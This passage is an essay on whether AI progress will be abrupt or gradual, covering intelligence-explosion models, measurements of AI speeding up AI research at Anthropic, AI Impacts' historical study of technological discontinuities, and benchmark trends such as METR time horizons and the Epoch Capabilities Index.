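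The Forethought report estimates *r* directly. It cites Epoch AI's estimates of 1.4 for image recognition (range 0.8 to 2.4) and 0.8 for computer chess. After adjusting for improvements these estimates miss, such as new abilities, it gives a best guess between 1 and 4. Because all the data came from years in which researchers had more and more hardware for their experiments, it then lowers this to between 0.5 and 2, a range that extends well above and below the threshold.

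Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that such models let enough weak researchers replace any strong one. The models imply that a large enough group of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work it does per computer on those tasks.

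An intelligence explosion requires fast enough improvement in both AI's efficiency and the range of tasks it can do. If AI becomes more efficient but some tasks still need people, the speed of those people limits the pace of research. If AI learns more tasks without becoming more efficient, companies must spread the same computers over more work.

In Tadepalli's model, unlimited AI labour on half of the tasks would multiply research output by at most about 6. The limit rises to about 370 if AI does 90% of tasks, and to over 100,000 if it does 99%. No company has unlimited computers, so actual gains would be far smaller. Still, these limits somewhat support Yudkowsky's view, because they show how a steady rise in the share of automated work could have modest effects for years and very large ones as that share nears 100%.

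Tadepalli's central estimates of the returns are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, and an explosion occurs in 49% of simulations. The result depends most on the rate of efficiency progress. An explosion occurs in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of rates and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. Published estimates of this rate differ by a factor of ten, so the 49% figure mostly reflects uncertainty about the rate.

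The word "explosion" also covers some fairly mild cases. By Forethought's formula, a return of 1.07 makes each doubling only about 4% shorter than the last, so progress becomes twice as fast only after about 15 doublings. Progress might be extremely fast if the first doubling took a month, but most of that speed would come from automating the research, not from the feedback afterwards.

### Whether computing power would hold it back

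AIs that do research need computers to test their ideas and train new models. A million of them sharing enough computing power for a thousand people's experiments might spend most of their time waiting. Tadepalli's model counts only the computers that run the AIs, so the 49% figure could easily be too high.

Forethought gives several reasons why the wait for experiments might be shorter than it seems. More efficient software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. Researchers can learn a lot from small experiments. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth as much computing power. AI researchers could catch mistakes before an experiment starts and stop it as soon as the result is clear.

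Training a leading model also often takes months, so a self-improving AI might have to wait for each successor. Developers could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten the wait. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, they could cut a run to a third of its length and still use ten times as much effective computing. Forethought concludes that training time would probably delay an explosion but not prevent it. But a delay of weeks or months per generation counts against a takeoff within an hour, unless AI finds a way to improve without long training runs.

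If much of the recent progress in AI came from better algorithms, a software explosion is more plausible, because AI systems could do the work of finding them. But finding those algorithms may have required large experiments, in which case progress would slow if the supply of hardware stopped growing. Companies are still adding hardware quickly, so they may never face the fixed supply that models of a software explosion assume.

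### How much AI research AI already does

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company uses Claude in its own research. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its systems, up from a few percent before February 2025. A typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, a figure that Anthropic says almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

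Claude does best when somebody else has set the goal. In one test, it must speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code three times as fast on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

Choosing what to work on is harder for AI models. Anthropic took 129 moments at which its researchers had made a poor choice of next step and asked several models what they would have done. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session turned out, judged the best model's suggestion better than the human's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Because Anthropic picked moments when researchers had chosen poorly, this shows that the models are improving, but not that they have better judgement than researchers.

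In March 2026, the median answer among 130 research staff was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* points out that the meaning of this figure is unclear. It could mean that the AI is as valuable to Anthropic as having all its technical staff do four hours of work in every hour. But people can work four times as fast on their usual projects without making progress four times as fast, because experiments still take time and the projects that become easier may not be the most important.

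METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried to measure the overall effect. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks with access to internal data. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR acknowledges that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR thought Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised METR. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. AI still could not make highly significant contributions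 to the most important parts of training without human help.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) translate this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. In the chain-reaction picture, that corresponds to a factor *k* of about 0.4, still well below the threshold. But the speed-up was five months ahead of their own scenario, *AI 2027*. They now all expect that, unless people deliberately slow down, a company in 2027 would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI.

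Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, although Anthropic redacted that part of the analysis too.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, because they are uncertain about alignment. Kaplan was responding to a proposal from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Pretraining loss measures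 how well a model compresses text before reinforcement learning, so a limit based on it alone would miss any gains that AI researchers made in reinforcement learning.

Christiano was right that AI that is mediocre at research would come first, and such AI has already existed for much longer than a month. Yudkowsky could answer that the relevant period begins when AI can improve itself without people, which hasn't happened yet. That distinction is fair, but his original claim was about AI that is mediocre at self-improvement, which describes current models reasonably well. If Cotra's extrapolation is right, though, going from mediocre to great will have taken perhaps two or three years, which is too short for the economic transformation Christiano described.

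The cause of the speed-up is also in doubt. nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of short posts, suggested in November 2026 that Anthropic might simply have benefited from reasoning training later than OpenAI. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when its AI agents were too weak to have caused this, and then held steady. Anthropic's doubled in late 2025. If AI-driven research were compounding across the industry, one might expect the leading models' rate of progress to have doubled twice, to four times the original pace, but it had not.

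METR's guess that AI caused most of the acceleration deserves some weight because it rests partly on evidence that nostalgebraist could not see. If the acceleration came from reasoning training instead, Anthropic's progress should stay near its new pace, as OpenAI's did. If it came from AI doing research, progress should speed up again as better models take over more of the work, unless computing power limits it.

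## AI Impacts' study of sudden jumps in past technologies

Christiano and Yudkowsky both appealed to the history of technology, but mostly from memory and with a handful of examples each. Between 2015 and 2020, researchers at AI Impacts instead collected data on pyramids, ships, cotton gins, explosives and much else, and calculated how far each new record exceeded the previous trend. The frequency of large jumps matters because the rarer they are, the stronger the evidence needed to predict one for AI.

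### How the researchers found and measured jumps

The project began by offering the public rewards, called "research bounties", for good historical examples. When Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise* reported on the bounties, the list of large jumps had only two entries, nuclear weapons and high-temperature superconductors. More suggestions came from friends, readers, questions on Facebook and Quora, and image searches for abrupt-looking graphs. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers gathered about ninety suggestions and never finished looking into about fifty of them.

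For each case, the researchers needed a measure of progress with historical data. For a cotton gin, which removes seeds from cotton, this could be the amount one worker cleans in a day, the cost of cleaning it, or the number of injuries. The choice often depended on what data they could find. They excluded measures that were bound to jump for uninteresting reasons, such as weekly deliveries of seltzer to Grace's street around the time her household found the cheapest shop for it.

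At each point in the data, a researcher decided what the trend had been up to then, nearly always a straight line or an exponential curve. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, and a new machine takes it to 800. The rise of 200 would have taken 100 years at the old rate. It took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts called a discontinuity of at least ten years moderate and one of at least a hundred years large.

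Because the method subtracts the years that have passed, it does not count some changes that would feel very sudden. If a technology stands still for a century and then makes a century's worth of progress in one step, its score is zero.

A high score may also mean only that the earlier trend is unknown. Two cotton gins, from 1747 and 1788, look like jumps of more than a thousand years each, but the researchers could easily have lacked records of earlier machines. For each discontinuity, a researcher therefore judged whether the new point lay clearly outside any plausible continuation of the earlier data, and AI Impacts called the discontinuity "robust" if it did. There was no formula for this, so the headline results rest partly on the researchers' judgement.

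### Nuclear weapons as a measured jump

The jump to nuclear weapons is the most famous of these, and one of the largest. An explosive's power for its weight is usually measured by how many kilograms of TNT would match one kilogram of it. Chemical explosives rose from about 0.5 to about 2 on this measure over roughly a thousand years, and nuclear weapons then reached about 4,500 in 1945.

If the earlier fourfold rise over a thousand years was exponential, the old rate was one doubling every 500 years. At that rate, going from 2 to 4,500, about 11.1 doublings, would have taken roughly 5,600 years. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the jump at around 7,000 years, or more than 3,000 if the trend excludes early gunpowder. On a linear trend of 1.5 units per thousand years, the rise from 2 to 4,500 would take about three million years. The size in years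 is therefore not very meaningful, but the jump is enormous on any of these curves.

Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, gave two reasons for the sudden jump in explosive power that came with nuclear weapons. The first is the large gap between the energy in chemical and nuclear sources. TNT stores 4.6 megajoules per kilogram, and hydrogen, the richest chemical fuel on Grace's list, stores 142. The decay of tritium, the weakest nuclear source, releases more than 580,000 megajoules per kilogram. The second reason is that a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material, so engineers couldn't start with a weak bomb and improve it. New technologies usually start with a smaller advantage. For example, the first jet-powered cars to overtake piston-engined ones were only a little faster, and then kept improving.

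A commenter objected that weak nuclear explosions are possible. A bomb made from the plutonium in ordinary reactors might blow itself apart before releasing much of its energy, and the American Davy Crockett weapon had the force of only about 10 tons of TNT. This weakens the second reason. But the Davy Crockett was very small, so it released far more energy per kilogram than any chemical explosive.

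Rick Korzekwa, who worked on the AI Impacts project, thought the way people built the atomic bomb mattered as well as the physics. In *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, he argued that the first version of a new technology is almost always terrible, and that nuclear weapons are the clearest exception. The Manhattan Project had to produce a usable weapon quickly, in secret and from extremely scarce materials, so its engineers solved many practical problems before they tested anything. The laser's advantage over other light sources was at least as great, but the first laser wasn't very useful, because building another was cheap and nobody needed to get it right the first time. One reader disagreed, insisting that physics alone explained the bomb. If Korzekwa is right, jumps are more likely when each attempt is very expensive. He thought the history of the bomb should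 make people more worried about AGI.

Explosive power per dollar, by contrast, shows no sign of a jump, though the figures are rough. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,400 a ton around 1920. Once the factories existed, an early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it could replace, or $111,000 with development costs included. The lack of a jump fits Christiano's expectation that progress is smooth in whatever many people are trying to improve. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests the same explanation.

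*The abruptness of nuclear weapons* starts from the same cost estimates and finds that atomic bombs were about as expensive as firebombing during the war and ten times cheaper by 1950. It says that a four-year lead in nuclear weapons would still have amounted to a decisive strategic advantage. Costs can therefore change smoothly while one country gains the power to defeat all the others.

People who compare AI to nuclear weapons often have another kind of suddenness in mind, as Yudkowsky did when he compared it to the chain reaction in a single pile of uranium. *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) points out that the chain reaction has almost nothing to do with the jump in explosives, since chemical explosives also work by chain reaction. The jump came from moving to a much richer source of energy. Scientists discovered fission in 1938, and even if bombs had improved steadily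 from then until 1945, each year would have brought about a thousand years of progress at the earlier rate. Grace saw no obvious counterpart in AI to the gap between chemical and nuclear energy.

### The ten large jumps

Grace (2020) reported the main results that April in *Discontinuous progress in history*. The researchers found ten events that clearly produced more than a century's worth of progress at once on at least one measure. The sizes in the table come mostly from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a page the group kept updating until that month.

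| Event | Year | What jumped | Years of progress at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | About 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | More than 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Size of the largest ship | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
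| Paris Gun | 1918 | Greatest altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | More than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power per weight | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) | 1957 | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | About 500 |
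| The ceramic YBa<sub>2</sub>Cu<sub>3</sub>O<sub>7</sub> | 1987 | Warmest temperature at which a material conducts electricity without resistance | 140 |

Several of these mattered much less than you would expect from their scores. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its owners never filled the holds and ran it at a loss for years. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so anything longer than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. The cable failed after about a month. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles high, compared with a previous record of around one mile, but it was inaccurate, wore out its barrels quickly and was mainly useful for frightening Parisians. Only nuclear weapons and the ICBM quickly changed the balance of power between countries.

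Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contained at least one large robust jump. The average trend had a 0.1% chance of such a jump in any given year, and these jumps accounted for 14% of all progress. Grace's post gives the number of trends as 37 in one place and 38 in another, and the research page uses 38.

The last two figures can describe the same history. Suppose a measure rises from 0 to 100 in a thousand years, with 86 points of gradual progress and one jump of 14. The jump has a 0.1% chance of falling in any particular year, but a 14% chance of spanning any particular level, such as 60. People who worry about takeoff mostly want to know whether AI will leap past a certain level of ability, so the 14% is the more relevant base rate.

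It is also well below the 32% for a jump anywhere in a trend's history. Grace said on AXRP in 2021 that large jumps were "not never, but it's not that common" and that a jump at a particular level of progress was much less likely than one at some point. Christiano's 30% for an abrupt takeoff was about twice the lower rate, though his test concerned how quickly the economy would speed up, not jumps in Grace's sense.

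The yearly figure is less reliable. It averages the rates of the individual trends, so a short trend counts as much as one that goes back thousands of years. Dividing the total number of jumps by the total number of years gives about 0.02%, one-fifth as high, mainly because the ancient trends add so many years with poor data.

### Thresholds that hide progress

The first non-stop transatlantic flight shows how gradual improvement can produce a sudden record. Ships held the record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, and passenger liners had been getting steadily faster for about eighty years. In 1903 the Wright Flyer could reach about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest liner in 1909, so it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend if it could have crossed the ocean at that speed.

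The first aeroplane could fly only a few hundred feet, and a non-stop Atlantic crossing requires about 1,600 miles. Aeroplanes got faster over the next sixteen years without affecting the record for the fastest crossing. That progress showed up in the record all at once when John Alcock and Arthur Brown had enough range to cross, which they did in about 16 hours, at around four times the speed of the best liner.

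The ICBM is an even clearer case, because a missile's range depends on its speed. It coasts after its engines stop, so it must be moving very fast by then to cross an ocean. If one ignores air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a missile with just enough speed to travel a distance *R* has a horizontal speed of √(*gR*/2), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. For 1,600 miles, that is about 3.6 kilometres a second, or 7,000 knots. The first missile to cross the Atlantic therefore had to be more than twenty times as fast as the previous record in AI Impacts' data, which was 288 knots.

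In August 1957, the Soviet Union successfully tested the R-7 rocket, which flew at around 10,000 knots. It cut the time to deliver a weapon from Moscow to New York from about 14 hours to about 24 minutes. Grace argued that people could have predicted this jump. Anyone who tracked rockets separately from aircraft would have seen that rockets were improving faster, and could have worked out that delivery times would drop sharply once a rocket had the range. The jump wasn't inevitable, since aircraft might have kept pace or rockets might have improved more slowly.

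Both sides can use this mechanism. It supports Yudkowsky's claim that effects can change suddenly while the underlying technology improves smoothly. For example, AI might be useless for running a research project alone until it can go weeks without a serious mistake, and by then it might already think far faster than people. The mechanism also supports Christiano's belief that careful observers can see such changes coming. But observers of missile development knew that range was what mattered and how many more miles were needed, while nobody knows with much confidence which measure matters for AI or how far it has left to go.

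### Where jumps were most common

The researchers found the most discontinuities in what they called product features, qualities that are good to have but aren't the main point of a product, such as the size of a ship. These 16 trends averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. For large discontinuities, the averages were 2 and 0.3. Six trends came closer to measuring what a product is for, such as how much cotton a worker can clean in a day, and none of them had a large discontinuity that the researchers trusted enough to count. Three trends that measured something like overall value had no discontinuities.

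This is what Christiano would expect if competition makes progress smooth in the things people care about most. But the support is weak, because features are easier to measure than overall value, so jumps in them are easier to find, and the data on overall value were especially poor. Grace still listed as an open question whether trends are smoother when people put more effort into improving them.

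Important inventions didn't always produce jumps. After the printing press, the number of books produced in Western Europe began to double every 43 years instead of every 104, but the researchers found no robust jump. Penicillin didn't cause a sudden drop in American syphilis deaths, partly because the previous drug was already so much better than mercury that people called it the "magic bullet".

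Jumps also tended to come with lasting changes in the speed of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends sped up or slowed down sharply at some point, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Nuclear weapons became about a thousand times more powerful for their weight between 1945 and 1960. Grace concluded that if the pattern is real, somebody who sees one jump should expect more fast progress to follow. She called this a quick observation that needed checking.

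Part of the pattern probably comes from the method. If a measure that has been rising by 1 unit a year starts rising by 20, the first year of faster growth equals 20 years of growth at the old rate. It therefore counts as a discontinuity of 19 years, even though the graph only bends. The researchers usually waited until the third point to accept a new growth rate, so a sharp bend could easily count as one or two jumps.

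The results moved Grace, one of the best-known critics of the abrupt view, slightly towards it. She wrote that jumps had proved "more common than I thought previously (though still not that common)". At first, she had taken the difficulty of finding good examples as a sign that there were few. Later, better suggestions came in, and the researchers found jumps where they weren't looking for them. The more systematic method also picked up many doubtful cases that nobody would notice on a graph.

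### How much the numbers say about AI

The main weakness is how the researchers chose the trends. They were looking for jumps and mostly investigated cases where somebody already suspected one, so the 32% is far too high for technology in general. AI Impacts calls its figures a "loose upper bound" for this reason. The researchers may also have missed some jumps, which would lower the figures, because they looked at some trends for only part of their history.

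The results also depend on which curve is fitted to the past trend. From the seventeenth century onwards, the size of British Royal Navy warships grew roughly along a hyperbola, a curve that rises ever more steeply and reaches infinity at a definite date, in this case in the late 1860s. The *Great Eastern* is about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend but only 11 or 13 years ahead of the hyperbola, depending on how one measures size. The lead over the hyperbola could hardly have been larger, because that curve predicted ships of unlimited size only about that much later. All the jumps in the Royal Navy's own ships also disappear when the hyperbola is used.

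Hyperbolic growth matters for AI because some models of self-improvement predict it. If AI followed such a curve, researchers would record one jump after another if they expected exponential growth, but none if they expected hyperbolic growth. But the hyperbola predicted ship sizes very badly after the *Great Eastern*. By many measures, it took about forty years for anyone to build a larger ship.

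Nuño Sempere, an independent researcher, ran into the same problem when he studied how quickly people have travelled around the world. In *Discontinuous Progress*, he describes how ships got faster, aeroplanes beat their times, and Yuri Gagarin then beat the aeroplanes in a rocket. The record times follow a fairly regular curve over the whole period, but somebody who knew only about nineteenth-century ships couldn't have predicted rockets. Whether any of these changes counts as a jump depends on the model used to extrapolate.

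Only two of the 38 trends were about AI. The ratings of chess programs rose so smoothly from 1984 to 2018 that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out. AlexNet, a neural network that greatly improved image labelling in 2012, was also only a few years ahead of its trend, but that trend covered just two years. Neither trend is much evidence about general-purpose systems, and both predate the language models that later became central to the dispute.

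### Sempere's survey of fifty technologies

Sempere later tried to get a fairer sample by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, whose editors presumably weren't thinking about jumps when they wrote it. He read about each one, usually in its Wikipedia article, and judged whether its history contained a discontinuity. He posted his full table under *conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*, the transcript of one of the 2021 MIRI conversations.

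| Sempere's judgement | Technologies | Of these, with a big jump |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 19 | 11 |
| Maybe | 13 | 1 |
| Probably not | 18 | None |

Twelve of the 50 technologies, or 24%, therefore had a big jump. Sempere guessed that a third of these would count as large and robust under AI Impacts' stricter method, which gives 8%, which he rounded to about 10%. For technologies that do have such a jump, he estimated a chance of about 1% a year, or 0.1% a year across all technologies. This matches AI Impacts' yearly figure, perhaps by coincidence, because both depend heavily on when one starts counting.

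A researcher from AI Impacts compared the two lists, which had eight fields in common. Sempere had marked seven of these as having plausibly big jumps, but AI Impacts had found a large robust jump in only three of them. If the same proportion held for all the big jumps he had marked, about 10% of the 50 technologies would have one, which is close to Sempere's own guess. But seven cases is a very small sample, and AI Impacts had not chosen them at random.

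Sempere's sample is better than AI Impacts', but his judgements are much rougher. He counted printing as a big jump partly because he thought Europeans had applied a Chinese invention to a simpler alphabet. A commenter replied that European printers almost certainly had no contact with Chinese ones, and Sempere added a note that his explanation was probably wrong. He also counted the MOSFET, the type of transistor that made modern computer chips possible. Others pointed out that it was at first slower and less reliable than its rival, and that the computing power a dollar could buy kept rising at nearly the same rate when it appeared.

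Sempere estimated a roughly 30% chance of a large robust jump in AI at some point. He set this above his base rate partly because GPT-3 might have been a discontinuity, and he admitted that he had not derived the number in a principled way.

### What each side did with the history

Grace began her list of arguments about AGI from the low base rate of large jumps, and Rohin Shah started from about 5% in the 2021 discussion. Sempere objected that his survey showed a much higher rate. Shah accepted that 24% was reasonable for a big jump somewhere in the history of a field, but thought the chance in the case they were discussing was well below 5%, for four reasons:

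- The jump would have to come around the time AI reaches human level, not just at some point.
- People have worked on AI for sixty years and put a lot of effort into it, so they have probably already found the easy improvements.
- Nobody can point to anything in AI that should cause a jump, whereas people could have seen good reasons to expect one from nuclear weapons or spaceflight.
- The jump would have to be far larger than most of those on Sempere's list.

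The first reason is sound, and AI Impacts' figures of 32% and 14% suggest how much difference it makes. The third is more doubtful. Shah admitted he might be seeing the reasons for past jumps only in hindsight, and scientists discovered fission just seven years before the first bomb. Someone doing the same exercise in 1935 would have found little reason to expect a jump in explosives.

Bensinger doubted that this history was relevant. He asked people to imagine that an alien tells them in 1800 that entirely new physics will allow bombs that can destroy cities, and then to estimate how likely the first such bomb is to destroy the world. Bensinger called the history of boat and building sizes "a negligible input" to this question, because the answer depends on how the bomb works.

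Shah defended his starting point with the example of Alice, a real person. Someone who knows only that she has a home in the United States can safely bet heavily against her having a fake skeleton hidden in it, because most people don't. If they learn that she runs a haunted house every Halloween, they should change their mind.

Richard Ngo partly agreed with Bensinger, since facts about explosives are weak evidence about intelligence. But he thought past technologies can also show how people make and misjudge discoveries. If great leaps of insight are rare, AGI is more likely to come by a path that doesn't need one. If people usually exaggerate how different a new technology is from the old one, they may be doing the same with AI. Ngo's point holds despite Bensinger's objection because people are still doing the research, though it will matter less as AI takes over more of the work.

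Some readers who leaned towards the abrupt view raised more basic objections. One commented on Korzekwa's post that for any invention, someone can find a measure and a period in which progress looks smooth, so the claim that progress is usually continuous explains nothing. Another argued that a smooth trend on a graph doesn't help the people it surprises, and asked whether progress in large ships had seemed continuous to the Aztecs.

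The complaint about measures also applies to jumps, because AI Impacts searched for measures that showed them. It is weaker against forecasts that name the measure in advance. The comparison with the Aztecs is harder to answer because Grace's method detects only whether a technology is ahead of its past trend. It doesn't detect whether anyone outside the field is ready for the technology, which is closer to what people fear about AI.

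## Whether AI progress itself has been smooth

AI Impacts had little data on AI itself. Researchers have since collected enough to apply the same test to it.

### AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2

Two of the cases Yudkowsky raised in 2021 came from DeepMind. AlphaGo beat the European Go champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1 in March 2016. DeepMind rated the 2015 version and its rivals on the Elo scale, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one in a single game.

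| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| GNU Go, a strong program of the mid-2000s | 431 |
| Crazy Stone, the best earlier program | 1,929 |
| AlphaGo with one graphics chip | 2,181 |
| AlphaGo on one machine with eight graphics chips | 2,890 |
| AlphaGo on many machines | 3,140 |

If GNU Go represents the best play of about 2005, Go programs gained roughly 1,500 rating points in the following decade, or 150 a year. At that pace, AlphaGo was more than six years ahead of the trend when running on one machine and about eight years ahead on many. But progress had slowed shortly before AlphaGo appeared. At 100 points a year, its leads would be about ten and twelve years. AI Impacts counts ten years as a moderate discontinuity, so AlphaGo is a borderline case.

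Much of AlphaGo's lead over Crazy Stone came from a jump in investment. Crazy Stone was mainly the work of one programmer, Rémi Coulom. DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014, listed twenty authors on its AlphaGo paper and ran the largest version in the table on 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips. With only one graphics chip, AlphaGo was rated 252 Elo points above Crazy Stone, a gain that would have taken less than two years at the older pace.

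AlphaGo then kept improving quickly, gaining about 1,700 points between October 2015 and January 2017 by DeepMind's later ratings, a yearly rate around nine times the old one. The change looks more sudden when compared with the years just before AlphaGo than with the whole history of Go programs. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) estimates that programs took more than thirty years to go from human beginner level to surpassing the best humans.

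AlphaFold 2 is harder to classify. In CASP, a contest held every two years, teams predict protein shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. Scores run from 0 to 100, and about 90 is as good as a laboratory measurement. On the hardest proteins, the best team's median score was around 40 in 2016 and had been no higher in the decade before. AlphaFold scored almost 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 scored 87 in 2020.

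The size of the 2020 jump depends on where the trend starts. The first AlphaFold had gained about 19 points in two years. At that pace, the next 28 points would have taken about three years. They took two, so the discontinuity is only one year. Academic teams had improved much more slowly before DeepMind entered. At one point a year, the same gain would have taken 28 years, so the discontinuity is 26 years.

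Computing power explains less of AlphaFold 2's advance than of AlphaGo's. Training AlphaFold 2 took about eleven days on 128 processor cores, which was modest for a large AI company. The advance came mostly from who was working on the problem and how. DeepMind's lead did not last long, though. By July 2021, the biochemist David Baker's group had published a program that came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy.

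Yudkowsky and Christiano also discussed whether such progress mattered outside the field. Yudkowsky said that AlphaFold 2 was good enough to start replacing other ways of finding a protein's shape, while the first AlphaFold was not, so a threshold in usefulness lay between them. But he didn't think either program had yet had much real-world impact.

Both cases support his claim that one company can suddenly outpace a field. They also fit Christiano's view that this happens mostly in fields with little investment. By 2026, AI as a whole was one of the most heavily funded fields in history, so a similar lead over every other developer would be much more surprising.

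### Emergent abilities and the choice of score

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues used the term "emergent abilities" for abilities that larger language models have, smaller ones lack, and nobody could predict by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. For example, models might score close to zero on three-digit addition below a certain size and do well above it. People worried that dangerous abilities could appear in the same way.

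In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many apparent jumps in language models' abilities came from how the tests were scored. On a large collection of tests called BIG-bench, more than 92% of the apparent cases involved two kinds of score, neither of which gives credit for a nearly correct answer. When the researchers gave GPT-3 models partial credit for getting most of a sum's digits right, performance improved smoothly with size. Small test sets had also made the jumps look sharper, because a model that is right once in a thousand attempts will usually score zero on a hundred questions.

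A score can also hide a jump in ability. If an index averages fifty tests and a model goes from 0% to 100% on one of them, the index rises by only two points, even if that test measures the ability to build a weapon. Partial credit can also hide a jump. A program with one wrong character gets a nearly perfect score if it is graded character by character, but it may not run. Schaeffer and colleagues gave good reasons to distrust many reported jumps in ability, but smooth scores don't rule out real jumps.

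### How long a task AI can complete

The most widely cited measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon, described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR times skilled people on tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then fits a curve that predicts how an AI's chance of success falls as tasks take people longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

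The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an AI can work without help. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

From 2019 to early 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. METR found that an exponential curve fitted this period much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. Growth then sped up. After METR revised its estimates in January 2026, *METR Time Horizons* put the new pace at about tenfold a year and predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets.

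The growth in the length of tasks AI can complete had not slowed by November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this horizon was doubling every 3.6 months, still about tenfold a year. At that rate, it would reach a working year in about 20 months. A smooth trend can therefore take AI from small projects to very large ones in less time than most governments need to pass a law.

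The measurements are too imprecise to rule out modest jumps. Understanding AI notes that METR's time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, ranged from 5 to 66 hours. The top of that range is almost four doublings above the bottom, or about 13 months of progress at the latest pace. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so few tasks remained that could show where it would fail. In May, METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

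METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. In the title of the November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe the abilities relevant to AI research as improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes one test in which models had to design new evaluations of AI. METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful, but newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 received the grade "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

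### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI combines results from dozens of benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI finds that the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models.

In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, according to *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November. The previous record was GPT-6 Astra's 169. At 14 points a year, the five-point gain equals a little over four months of progress. AI Impacts would also subtract the time since GPT-6 Astra came out, so the discontinuity is even smaller.

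Anthropic's Fable 5.2 beat the trend by somewhat more than it beat its closest rival. Epoch AI's trend line, which uses records up to June 2026, reaches 168 in mid-November. Fable 5.2 scored six points above that, which put it about five months ahead of the trend. Its score was near the top of the range in which Epoch AI expected 90% of new records to fall, 164.5 to 174.1. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched the score about a week later.

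On this scale, AI Impacts' threshold of ten years of progress would be 140 points at the current pace, nearly three times the distance between GPT-4 and Fable 5.2. A much smaller jump could still be dangerous, since a company only two years ahead of everyone else might be overwhelmingly powerful.

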